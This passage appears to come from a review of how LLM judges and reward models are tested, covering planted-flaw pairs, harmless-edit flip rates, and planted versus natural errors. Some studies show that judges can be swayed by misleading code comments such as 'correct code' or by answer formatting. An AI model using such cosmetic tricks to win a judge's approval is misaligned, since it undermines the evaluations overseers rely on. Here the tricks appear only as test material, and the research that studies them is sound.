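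Tang and colleagues filtered 1,200 generated pairs down to a test set of 652. Of the 1,200, 821 passed automatic checks by GPT-5.5, which was told the intended flaw. The team then removed 118 pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong, since such pairs don't help rank the judges. They examined 120 of the remaining pairs by hand and removed the 17 that had a wrong or ambiguous label. Most of those 17 were among the hardest pairs, so the team also dropped the hardest 5% of the pairs that were left.

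Dropping the hardest pairs may also remove real flaws that most judges miss. Putting those pairs back hardly changed the ranking, but without them the test is less informative about the hardest flaws. The checks also removed a larger share of pairs for some flaw types than for others. Only 30 of 174 disorganised pairs passed, mostly because the flawed reply was too clear to count as disorganised.

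Tang and colleagues also had the judges score 100 pairs pointwise, from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clean conversations more than four points higher than flawed ones, while the gap for each of the three weakest judges was less than one point. The pointwise and pairwise rankings correlated at 0.81, so a judge's rank in one format is only a fair guide to its rank in the other.

### Wrong steps and wrong answers in mathematics

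In RankJudge, judges look for flaws that make a reply worse. A solution to a mathematics problem can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer, so such solutions can be used to test whether a judge checks the steps. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tests this for a metric that counts a solution only if its final answer is correct and a judge approves the reasoning.

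They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four flawed copies of each:

- **Wrong intermediate number:** one number in the middle of the solution changes slightly, for example by one or two, and the final answer stays correct.
- **Missing reasoning:** the last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the correct final answer follows the gap.
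- **Wrong final answer:** only the final answer changes.
- **Consistent wrong answer:** the same wrong value replaces the correct answer wherever it appears, so the reasoning seems to support it.

Three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter model R1-distill, is the judge the metric's creators used. The table shows how often each judge accepted the solutions.

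| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Wrong intermediate number | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Missing reasoning | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrong final answer | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

V4-Flash rejected 6.9% of the solutions with a wrong intermediate number and 7.1% of the clean ones, so its detection rate minus its false alarm rate was about zero. For a wrong final answer, the difference was 75 points. The other two judges were no better at detecting the wrong intermediate number.

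Solutions whose reasoning agrees with their wrong final answer contain at least as many errors as solutions where only the final answer is wrong, so a judge that checked the steps should accept them no more often. Yet V4-Flash accepted them about 7 points more often, and Qwen3.6 about 20 points more often. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges respond mainly to whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. R1-distill did not follow this pattern, but it accepted most wrong answers of either kind.

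Some of the missed intermediate errors may be excusable. The next steps still follow from the original number, so the edit can look like a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. The solutions were also long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets. But the prompt required solutions to be free of reasoning errors, including calculation errors. And on the fifth set, where the median was 3,700 tokens, the judges still accepted altered solutions about as often as clean ones.

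None of the three judges was a leading company's strongest model, but frontier judges miss flaws too. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier judges rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had a valid answer but invalid reasoning.

Taşaltı and colleagues gave several models 64 attempts at each problem. Requiring the judge's approval lowered the share of problems solved by 19.7 percentage points on average for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. Because the judge overlooks bad steps, the smaller drop is not evidence that newer models reason soundly.

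### Answers that meet or violate a rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a judge that applies written criteria. They sampled 500 medical conversations and picked one criterion for each, then had Mistral-7B write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B judged each answer separately. The 493 valid pairs came out as follows:

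| | Rejects the violating answer | Accepts the violating answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the satisfying answer | 186 (37.7%) | 107 (21.7%) |
| Rejects the satisfying answer | 112 (22.7%) | 88 (17.8%) |

The verdict changed as intended in 37.7% of pairs (the joint correctness) and the wrong way in 17.8%. The paper reports that the verdict stayed the same in 39.6%, but its counts give 219 of 493, or 44.4%. The judge rejected 60% of the violating answers and 41% of the satisfying ones, so its detection rate was only about 20 points higher than its false alarm rate.

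Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as intended for 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. The judge rejected 82.4% of the Gemma answers under both the criterion and its reverse, although every answer should have met one of them if the two were exact opposites.

These figures are weak evidence about current judges, because Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. The researchers also ran their models at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Mistral-7B wrote the two answers separately, so they can differ in length, tone and content as well as in whether they meet the criterion. The pairs are therefore not strictly minimal, and something other than the criterion may cause a verdict to change. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but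 acknowledge that faulty answers or vague criteria may account for some of the failures.

### Interpreting a missed flaw

A miss on a well-made pair shows that the flaw was not enough to change the judge's verdict under that prompt. That is a defect if the verdict decides which answers a model learns from. But the judge may have noticed the flaw and considered it minor, and its scores or written reasons can help show whether it did. In RankJudge, a judge can find the turn that contains the flaw and still lose credit for labeling the flaw "evasion."

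A miss also does not prove that the model cannot find the flaw. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score on LLMBar by almost ten points. But when Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts to correct Claude Opus 4.7's errors, none brought it up to the level of the older Opus 4.6. They suggest that Opus 4.7 decided too quickly, since it could choose how long to think and used about a third as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

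A judge can also miss a flaw by chance. R1-distill contradicted itself on 22% of the clean mathematics solutions on which it gave three verdicts, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6. Repeating the judgment shows how much of a miss rate comes from this inconsistency.

Catching a flaw can be just as ambiguous. Taşaltı and colleagues planted several flaws in the same solution and found that V4-Flash mostly checked whether the answer matched the reasoning. If they had planted only wrong final answers, V4-Flash would have seemed to check solutions well.

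### Flaw types and judge strength

The studies use different judges, tasks and rules for counting a flaw as caught, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The mathematics audit allows the fairest comparison between flaws because it keeps the judges and the original solutions the same. In that audit, V4-Flash rejected most solutions with a wrong number at the end, but a wrong number in the middle made no difference.

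Judges also seem to have trouble with omissions. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning left a visible gap but raised the judges' rejection rates by only 3 to 8 points. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best judges caught 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions planted in clinical notes. RankJudge's hardest flaw is also an omission, in which the assistant fails to ask a question. By contrast, judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) caught 87% of planted faults by majority vote.

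*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes pairs that test whether judges notice omissions. For some of these, a language model removed some of the cited material from a good answer and expanded the rest, so the answer covered less but stayed about as long, which made the pair harder to judge by length. The full set of 2,000 pairs also tests refusals, unsupported claims and padding. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, chose the correct answer in both presentation orders for 55.3% of the full set, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

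One likely reason omissions are hard to notice is that the judge must first work out what should have been there, whereas it can compare a statement with the source or the final answer. This would also explain why invented answers were among the easiest flaws to notice in RankJudge. A bad step in a long solution is of intermediate difficulty, because it appears in the text but the judge has to redo part of the work to see that it is wrong.

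Stronger judges catch more flaws overall, but a model that is good at other tasks is not always a good judge. In RankJudge, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and the open model Gemma 4 31B ranked above several proprietary ones. The benefit of a stronger judge depends on the flaw. V4-Flash, which is far larger than R1-distill, rejected 82% of wrong final answers, while R1-distill rejected 29%. However, neither model rejected solutions with a wrong intermediate number more often than clean ones.

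## Tests of whether judges ignore irrelevant differences

A judge can detect every planted flaw and still be unreliable, because it may also change its score in response to differences that don't matter. A judge that lowered its score after any edit would pass a test made only of flaw pairs. Detecting this problem requires neutral pairs, whose two versions differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the score.

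### Flip rate and repeat variation

The flip rate is the share of neutral pairs on which a judge's verdict changes. A pointwise judge flips when it accepts one version of an answer and rejects the other. For a pairwise judge, testers can make the same harmless change to both answers and see whether the preference reverses. If the judge gives scores, testers have to decide how large a score difference counts as a flip.

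Judges such as R1-distill sometimes give different verdicts on the same input, so some flips would happen even without the irrelevant change. To measure this repeat flip rate, testers send the unchanged input several times and record how often the verdicts disagree. If the repeat flip rate is 11%, a flip rate of 12% is little evidence that the change affected the judge.

Subtracting the rate at which two runs on the original disagree from the rate at which the original and a reworded copy get different verdicts can still mislead. Suppose a judge accepts the original on 90% of runs and the copy on 70%. The two versions get different verdicts 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), while two runs on the original disagree 18% of the time, so the rewording seems to add 16 points of disagreement. If the acceptance rates are swapped, the two versions still get different verdicts 34% of the time,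 but two runs on the original disagree 42% of the time. The rewording then seems to make the judge more consistent, although it changed the acceptance rate by the same 20 points. Comparing the two versions' acceptance rates over several runs avoids this problem.

### Reward models and harmless rewording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 changes to the prompts and answers in RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The changes fall into three groups:

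- **Controlled changes** follow a template, such as adding quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation.
- **Naturalistic changes** imitate ordinary noise and include paraphrases, typos, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Domain-targeted changes** apply to code, mathematics or safety prompts, for example by shortening a program's variable names.

Most of these edits change both answers in the same way. Quotation marks might make an answer slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the better one should still win. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how far ranking accuracy fell. The drop in accuracy can understate how many verdicts changed. If ten verdicts in 100 change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, 18 have changed, but accuracy falls by only two points.

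They tested ten of the leading models on RewardBench, seven that output a score and three that name the better answer. All of them lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones. The scoring model that did best on the original test was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong solution has it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced reward models' ranking accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. The models had apparently learned to favour the box, which the original test could not reveal because the box always came with the right answer.

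Other changes are less convincing as tests of bias. One encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so a reward model may fail because it cannot decode the question. Another adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one. The comments don't change how the programs run, but few developers would submit code like that. The drops after typos and paraphrases are more relevant to ordinary use.

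### Code that looks more convincing

Harmless edits are easier to verify in code, because a comment or an unused function doesn't affect what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested pointwise judges on solutions that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems with one correct and one wrong solution each, and removed the existing comments. They then added misleading comments or unused functions, or gave variables random names.

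The table shows how often Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the Python solutions. The last column is the difference between the two figures, which equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Version | Accepts correct code | Accepts wrong code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7% | 36.5% | 43.2 |
| Comment says "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 39.9 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 |
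| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 38.4 |
| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.3% | 36.0 |
| Comments describe the wrong task | 68.8% | 23.5% | 45.3 |

The comment "correct code" made the judge accept more of both correct and wrong code, and comments describing the wrong task made it accept less of both. In each case the gap between the two acceptance rates changed by only a few points, so these comments acted mostly like a lower or higher pass mark and did much less damage to the judge's ability to tell good code from bad. The random names and unused functions acted like a lower pass mark and also damaged that ability, since acceptance of wrong code rose more than acceptance of correct code.

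When variable names were replaced with random ones, Gemini accepted slightly less code if the new names had one letter, but more if they had two or more, and the increase grew with the length of the names. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. That explanation is untested, and people tend to find long random names harder to read.

The unused functions came from correct solutions to other problems. Adding one had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding eight to the Python solutions made them more than five times as long and raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong code by 17 points. This experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

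All the judges reacted to at least some of the edits, but not equally. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python code from 49.0% to 83.3%, and of wrong code from 16.5% to 41.9%. GPT-4o reacted less to that comment, but it reacted more than GPT-4o mini, its smaller version, to comments describing the wrong task.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. Random variable names still raised its acceptance of wrong code by 7.4 points, compared with 11.7 without the test cases, and its average accuracy on the unedited solutions fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. All these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

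### Changes to the judge's instructions

Auditors can also make a harmless edit to the judge's instructions and leave the answer unchanged. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) used *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, to test DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 250 MT-Bench conversations, which it scored from 1 to 10. Reordering the scoring criteria moved the score by more than one point in 15.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% when the judge was rerun without changes. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

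When testers reword a judge's instructions, the new wording must not change what the verdict means. "Is this answer accurate?" and "Does this answer contain errors?" require the same judgment, but a correct answer should get a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second. A tester who compared the raw replies would record a flip for every answer that the judge had assessed consistently, and no flips for a judge that said "yes" to everything. If many judges show nearly the same high flip rate on such a test, the test is probably the cause. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping the meaning of each label fixed, or by converting the replies to a common set of labels before comparing them.

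The flip rate also depends on the number of possible verdicts. A small shift in a judge's assessment may turn a 4 into a 3 on a five-point scale, which counts as a flip, but leave a pass/fail verdict unchanged. Flip rates are therefore only comparable between tasks with similar scales.

### Judge Reliability Harness

Several newer tools combine harmless edits with edits that should change the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND. The tool reformats an answer, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, and rewrites it so that the correct verdict reverses. It also submits unchanged copies to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary between repeats. A conference abstract for the paper calls the two abilities these edits test consistency and discriminative accuracy.

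For agents, the tool edits the record of a whole task so that it either breaks or meets the rubric. Dev and colleagues made 16 edited records of each kind from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents:

| Judge | Violations missed (of 16) | False alarms (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed the most violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the most false alarms. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick matched the best judge on both measures, so a low miss rate did not require more false alarms here. But with so few records, a gap of three could easily be due to chance.

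The tool's other results need careful reading, because it counts a verdict as correct if it matches the expected score, not if it matches the judge's own verdict on the original. A low figure can therefore reflect ordinary grading errors as well as sensitivity to the edit. The unchanged copies help separate the two. These are averages over four judges, with ten source texts from each benchmark:

| Test | Persuade (school essays, scored 1–6) | FORTRESS (security risks, pass or fail) |
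|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5% | 83.3% |
| Three kinds of layout change | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than wording changes do. But on the essays, the judges performed about as badly on unchanged copies as on copies with a new layout, so layout was probably not the main problem. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing harmed performance much more than layout changes did. The judges gave the intended verdict on only 50% of the FORTRESS answers that the tool had rewritten to reverse the label, which suggests that they also struggled with relevant changes.

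### MAWILE

MAWILE can edit a judge's prompt, its rubric, the user's request or the answer. A language model proposes edits that suit the task, and the person running the audit can change the list before starting. The list for the MT-Bench audit omitted edits that only changed an answer's length, because the rubric rewarded depth and a longer answer might deserve a higher score.

The tool reports a repeat flip rate, a flip rate for harmless edits, and a detection rate for edits that should lower the score. Some of the score-lowering edits leave the answer unchanged and add to the request a requirement that the answer does not meet. The table gives the results when Kimi K3 wrote the edits. In Search Arena, judges compare two answers based on web searches, and in GSM8K they decide whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. Hassell and colleagues did not measure detection for pairwise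 judges, because damaging one answer does not necessarily make it worse than the other.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Repeat flips | Flips after harmless edits | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.0% | 5.2% | 10.5% | – |
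| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1% | 2.6% | 8.1% | – |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3% | 0.4% | 13.8% | – |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |

Gemma's results on Search Arena show why testing a judge on repeated inputs cannot replace testing it on harmless edits. Gemma almost always gave the same verdict when the input was repeated, but changed its verdict after nearly 14% of harmless edits. On GSM8K, it judged 90.8% of the original solutions correctly but detected only 9.2% of the damaged ones. A judge that approves nearly everything could produce both figures if most of the original solutions were correct.

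The detection rates depend heavily on which model writes the edits. When Qwen 3.8 Max wrote them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 48.6% of the damage on GSM8K instead of 67.6%. Across all the comparisons, switching the model that wrote the edits changed the detection rate by 7.5 points on average, but changed the flip rate for harmless edits by only 0.5 points. Writing an edit that changes nothing important is probably easier than writing damage of a consistent severity.

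### Judge Datasheet

A pair of identical answers is the purest neutral pair, because nothing in it can justify a preference. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Judge Datasheet, a standard test report for pairwise judges that starts with such pairs. "Dark current" is the paper's term for how often a judge picks a winner when neither answer is better. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in darkness.

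Llama 3.1 8B's poor result on this test came entirely from false preferences between empty or blank answers. It had none in 40 comparisons of identical real text. The errors on blank answers matter only if the judge would receive such answers in use.

The datasheet then uses answers that cover the same required points in different words. Showing each pair in both orders separates a preference for a wording from a preference for a position:

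| Verdicts in the two orders | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins both times | Stable preference for one wording |
| The same position wins both times | Position bias |
| One answer wins once, with one tie | One-sided preference |
| Two ties | No preference |

Suppose the judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and shows a stable preference in ten, position bias in 20, a one-sided preference (a winner in only one order) in ten and no preference in 60. It picks a winner in 70 of its 200 verdicts, or 35%, but consistently prefers one wording in only ten pairs. In the tests by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's preferences between equally good answers mostly conflicted when the order changed, while Qwen2.5 14B showed both position bias and stable preferences.

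To measure sensitivity, Usami and colleagues built answers that covered between zero and five required points, where each answer included all the points of the one below it. The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, sometimes preferred one of two equally good answers. A stricter instruction about when to choose a winner removed these preferences, but it also led the judge to declare ties between some answers that differed by one point. The judge still detected differences of five points.

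They later tested newer judges on 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, whose labels give the better answer. Each judge saw the better and the worse answer in both orders, for 204 verdicts, under a neutral instruction and a stricter one:

| Judge | Instruction | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
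| Qwen3.6 35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

One of Qwen2.5's verdicts under the strict instruction was invalid. On 102 pairs of identical answers, the only false preferences were two from gpt-oss-120b under the neutral instruction, so the strict instruction could not improve the three Qwen judges' results on that test. Elsewhere, it led Qwen2.5 to give 48 fewer correct verdicts and 19 fewer wrong ones, which may be worthwhile if a wrong choice is much worse than a tie.

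### Whether sensitivity and stability trade off

A judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 is never swayed by irrelevant differences, but it also never detects a flaw. Anything that makes a judge less likely to change its verdict moves it towards that extreme, so within a single judge there is likely to be some trade-off between ignoring irrelevant differences and detecting flaws. Qwen2.5's ties under the strict instruction are the clearest example.

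Across judges, sensitivity to damage had no consistent relationship with stability under harmless edits. On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were both more sensitive and more stable than Gemma. On MT-Bench the order reversed, and the judge that detected the most damage also flipped the most. The scoring rule may explain part of this. In the MT-Bench audit, a harmless edit counted as a flip only if the score moved by more than one point, but any fall counted as detecting damage. A judge whose scores vary slightly at random would therefore get some credit for detection by chance. Counting how often scores also fall after harmless edits would show how much of the detection rate is due to chance.

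Usami and colleagues also found judges that did well at both ignoring irrelevant differences and detecting faults. They wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. A separate program checked every permitted input. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b judged every equivalent pair a tie in both orders. Under the neutral instruction, they chose the correct program over the faulty one in 96% and 100% of comparisons, respectively. These tasks were much simpler than the contest problems that Moon and colleagues used, and the judges were instructed to ignore style and length, so the results don't show that newer judges have overcome the earlier biases.

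Training can also shift the balance. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. For a prompt x and a human score s, the loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term treats each paraphrase as a neutral pair. On its own it would be satisfied by a reward model that gave every answer the same score, so the first term has to keep the scores tied to quality. The table shows the ranking accuracy of an ordinary reward model and the one with the extra term, on the original test and after the harmless changes:

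| Part of RewardBench | Original: ordinary | Original: extra term | Changed: ordinary | Changed: extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The extra term lowered accuracy on every part of the original test but raised it on three of the four parts of the changed version. It also helped with changes other than paraphrasing. In hard chat, the average drop in accuracy from those changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed.

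Some of the accuracy lost on the original test may have come from shortcuts such as the mathematics format. Wu and colleagues found some support for this when they had each reward model pick the best of 64 sampled answers. In up to 59% of comparisons, Llama 3 70B preferred the answer picked by the model with the extra term. But Llama 3 70B had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have shared preferences with that reward model.

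Two separate averages also don't show how often a judge is right about both kinds of edit on the same answer. Suppose a judge passes the flaw pair for 70 of 100 originals and keeps its verdict on the reworded copy for 90. It could be right about all three versions (the original, the flawed copy and the reworded copy) for as few as 60 originals or as many as 70. Counting the originals for which it handles all three correctly would give the exact number. A judge that ignores every edit or reacts to every edit would score zero on this measure.

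## Whether planted flaws stand in for real errors

A judge's detection rate on flaw pairs predicts its behaviour in use only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as the errors models make themselves.

Planted flaws may not stand in for real errors, one reason being that the mix of error types differs. Suppose a judge detects 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of omissions. Its detection rate is 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but if four in five real errors are omissions, it catches only 42% of them. Testers who know the real mix can correct for this by reweighting their results, but that does not help if the planted omissions are easier to notice than real ones.

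### Why testers plant flaws anyway

Collecting real errors takes a lot of expert time. If 2% of a model's answers contain a serious error, experts have to check about 1,000 answers to find 20, and a detection rate of 70% measured on 20 errors is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *Tricky²* (2026), a dataset of programs that contain both human and model-made bugs, used GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to plant the model-made ones. The paper acknowledges that natural model errors would be more realistic, but says researchers often cannot tell which code a model wrote or get access to it.

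Planted errors can look realistic one at a time and still be unrepresentative as a set. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators thought students had written 83.7% of a model's faulty programs, and they rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' own. But 68% of the model's bugs were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, such as a loop that stops one step early, while 28% of the real submissions fitted none of the named categories. The model made textbook mistakes, and errors scored higher on the rating scale if they came from a single clear misconception.

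### Inserted and natural bugs in code

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code, provides the most direct comparison of planted and real errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

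The researchers tested the critic on additional inserted bugs and on natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear fault. People found the inserted bugs harder to spot and rated them more severe. Much of these differences comes from how the researchers chose the bugs. They asked contractors to confirm that an existing critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, whereas a person had already caught every natural bug.

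On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. CriticGPT thus kept its advantage on natural bugs, though its lead over people was smaller. These figures compare whole critiques, so they don't measure how often each critic found the bug.

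A version of CriticGPT that used reinforcement learning alone, without the usual search step when writing a critique, improved more on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's, which the researchers attribute to its caution and to ChatGPT's larger training budget. It was still better than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar budget, both at finding natural bugs and at avoiding false ones.

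Inserted bugs were still useful for training. In automated evaluations, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check against.

Longer critiques were more likely to mention the bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints or invented problems. The search step made this trade-off adjustable. It generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest sum of its reward score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus gave more complete critiques with more false claims. People made far fewer false claims than the models did, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between completeness and false claims would produce the best training data.

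They also looked for errors nobody had noticed by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who could read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Most of these answers did not involve code, so unless the critiques swayed the reviewers, the critic was finding errors unlike those it had trained on.

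The critic did worse on difficult natural errors. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. Tests identified the wrong solutions, so the set was not limited to errors that people had already found. But the researchers chose problems that were hard for ChatGPT, so these errors were probably harder than average.

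### Reviewing real changes to code

OpenAI moved away from inserted bugs when evaluating its later code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which people rated the reviewer's comments on recent changes to open-source projects. The reviewer was trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and, unlike CriticGPT, can read the whole codebase and run code.

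The developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 29% likely to be right. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a judge used as a training signal should have the opposite priorities, because missing an error is worse than a false alarm in training. A single detection rate on planted flaws therefore cannot show whether a judge is suited to both writing comments and providing a training signal.

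Another test measured how many known issues from OpenAI's own codebase the reviewer could find again. The reviewer found more of them in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and the gap matters because Codex and the reviewer share the same underlying model. The test contained only issues that people had already confirmed. Natural errors, like planted ones, can be a biased sample if they leave out what reviewers tend to miss.

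### When the planted errors match the real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether imitating real errors more closely would solve the problem. They examined the mistakes that small models made on four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, then wrote a program to plant similar ones. The program inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions, following each with a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step.

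The imitation was close. For 100 multiplication solutions with a natural error, the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. At least one matched the natural error exactly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Yet the trained models recognised planted errors much more often than errors from a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct solutions:

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
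|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu, Kapur and colleagues attribute the gap to context. The program planted errors at random places, but a model makes an error where it assigns a high probability to the wrong step, and a similar model will probably accept the same step. GPT-5.5 did better on RankJudge conversations it had written itself, but this result may therefore not extend to errors it makes by accident.

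These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they continued solutions instead of judging them. A stronger judge from another model family may notice errors that the model writing the solution misses. Still, the experiment shows that a planted error can be much easier to recognise than a natural one with the same text, because the surrounding work differs.

### Errors in medical reports

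*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' error counts with experts' counts on one dataset and with the known number of planted errors on another. In the first, RadEval, experts had counted the errors in three candidate reports for each of 148 chest X-rays. The second, RaTE-Eval, covers more kinds of scan but has only an overall expert score for each report, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 plant one to three errors in its reference reports by adding false findings or removing true ones.

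They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge always ranks reports in the same order as the known counts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Errors counted | False findings | Missing findings |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts (RadEval) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Planted by GPT-4.1 (RaTE-Eval) | 0.87–0.91 | 0.74–0.75 |

The judges seem far more reliable on planted errors than on real ones, but the tests differed in more than the type of error. The datasets cover different scans, and the experts' error counts contain mistakes, which lower agreement even for a perfect judge. The judges also compared each report with a reference. A report with planted errors was an edited copy of that reference, so any difference indicated an error, whereas a separately written report differs in many harmless ways.

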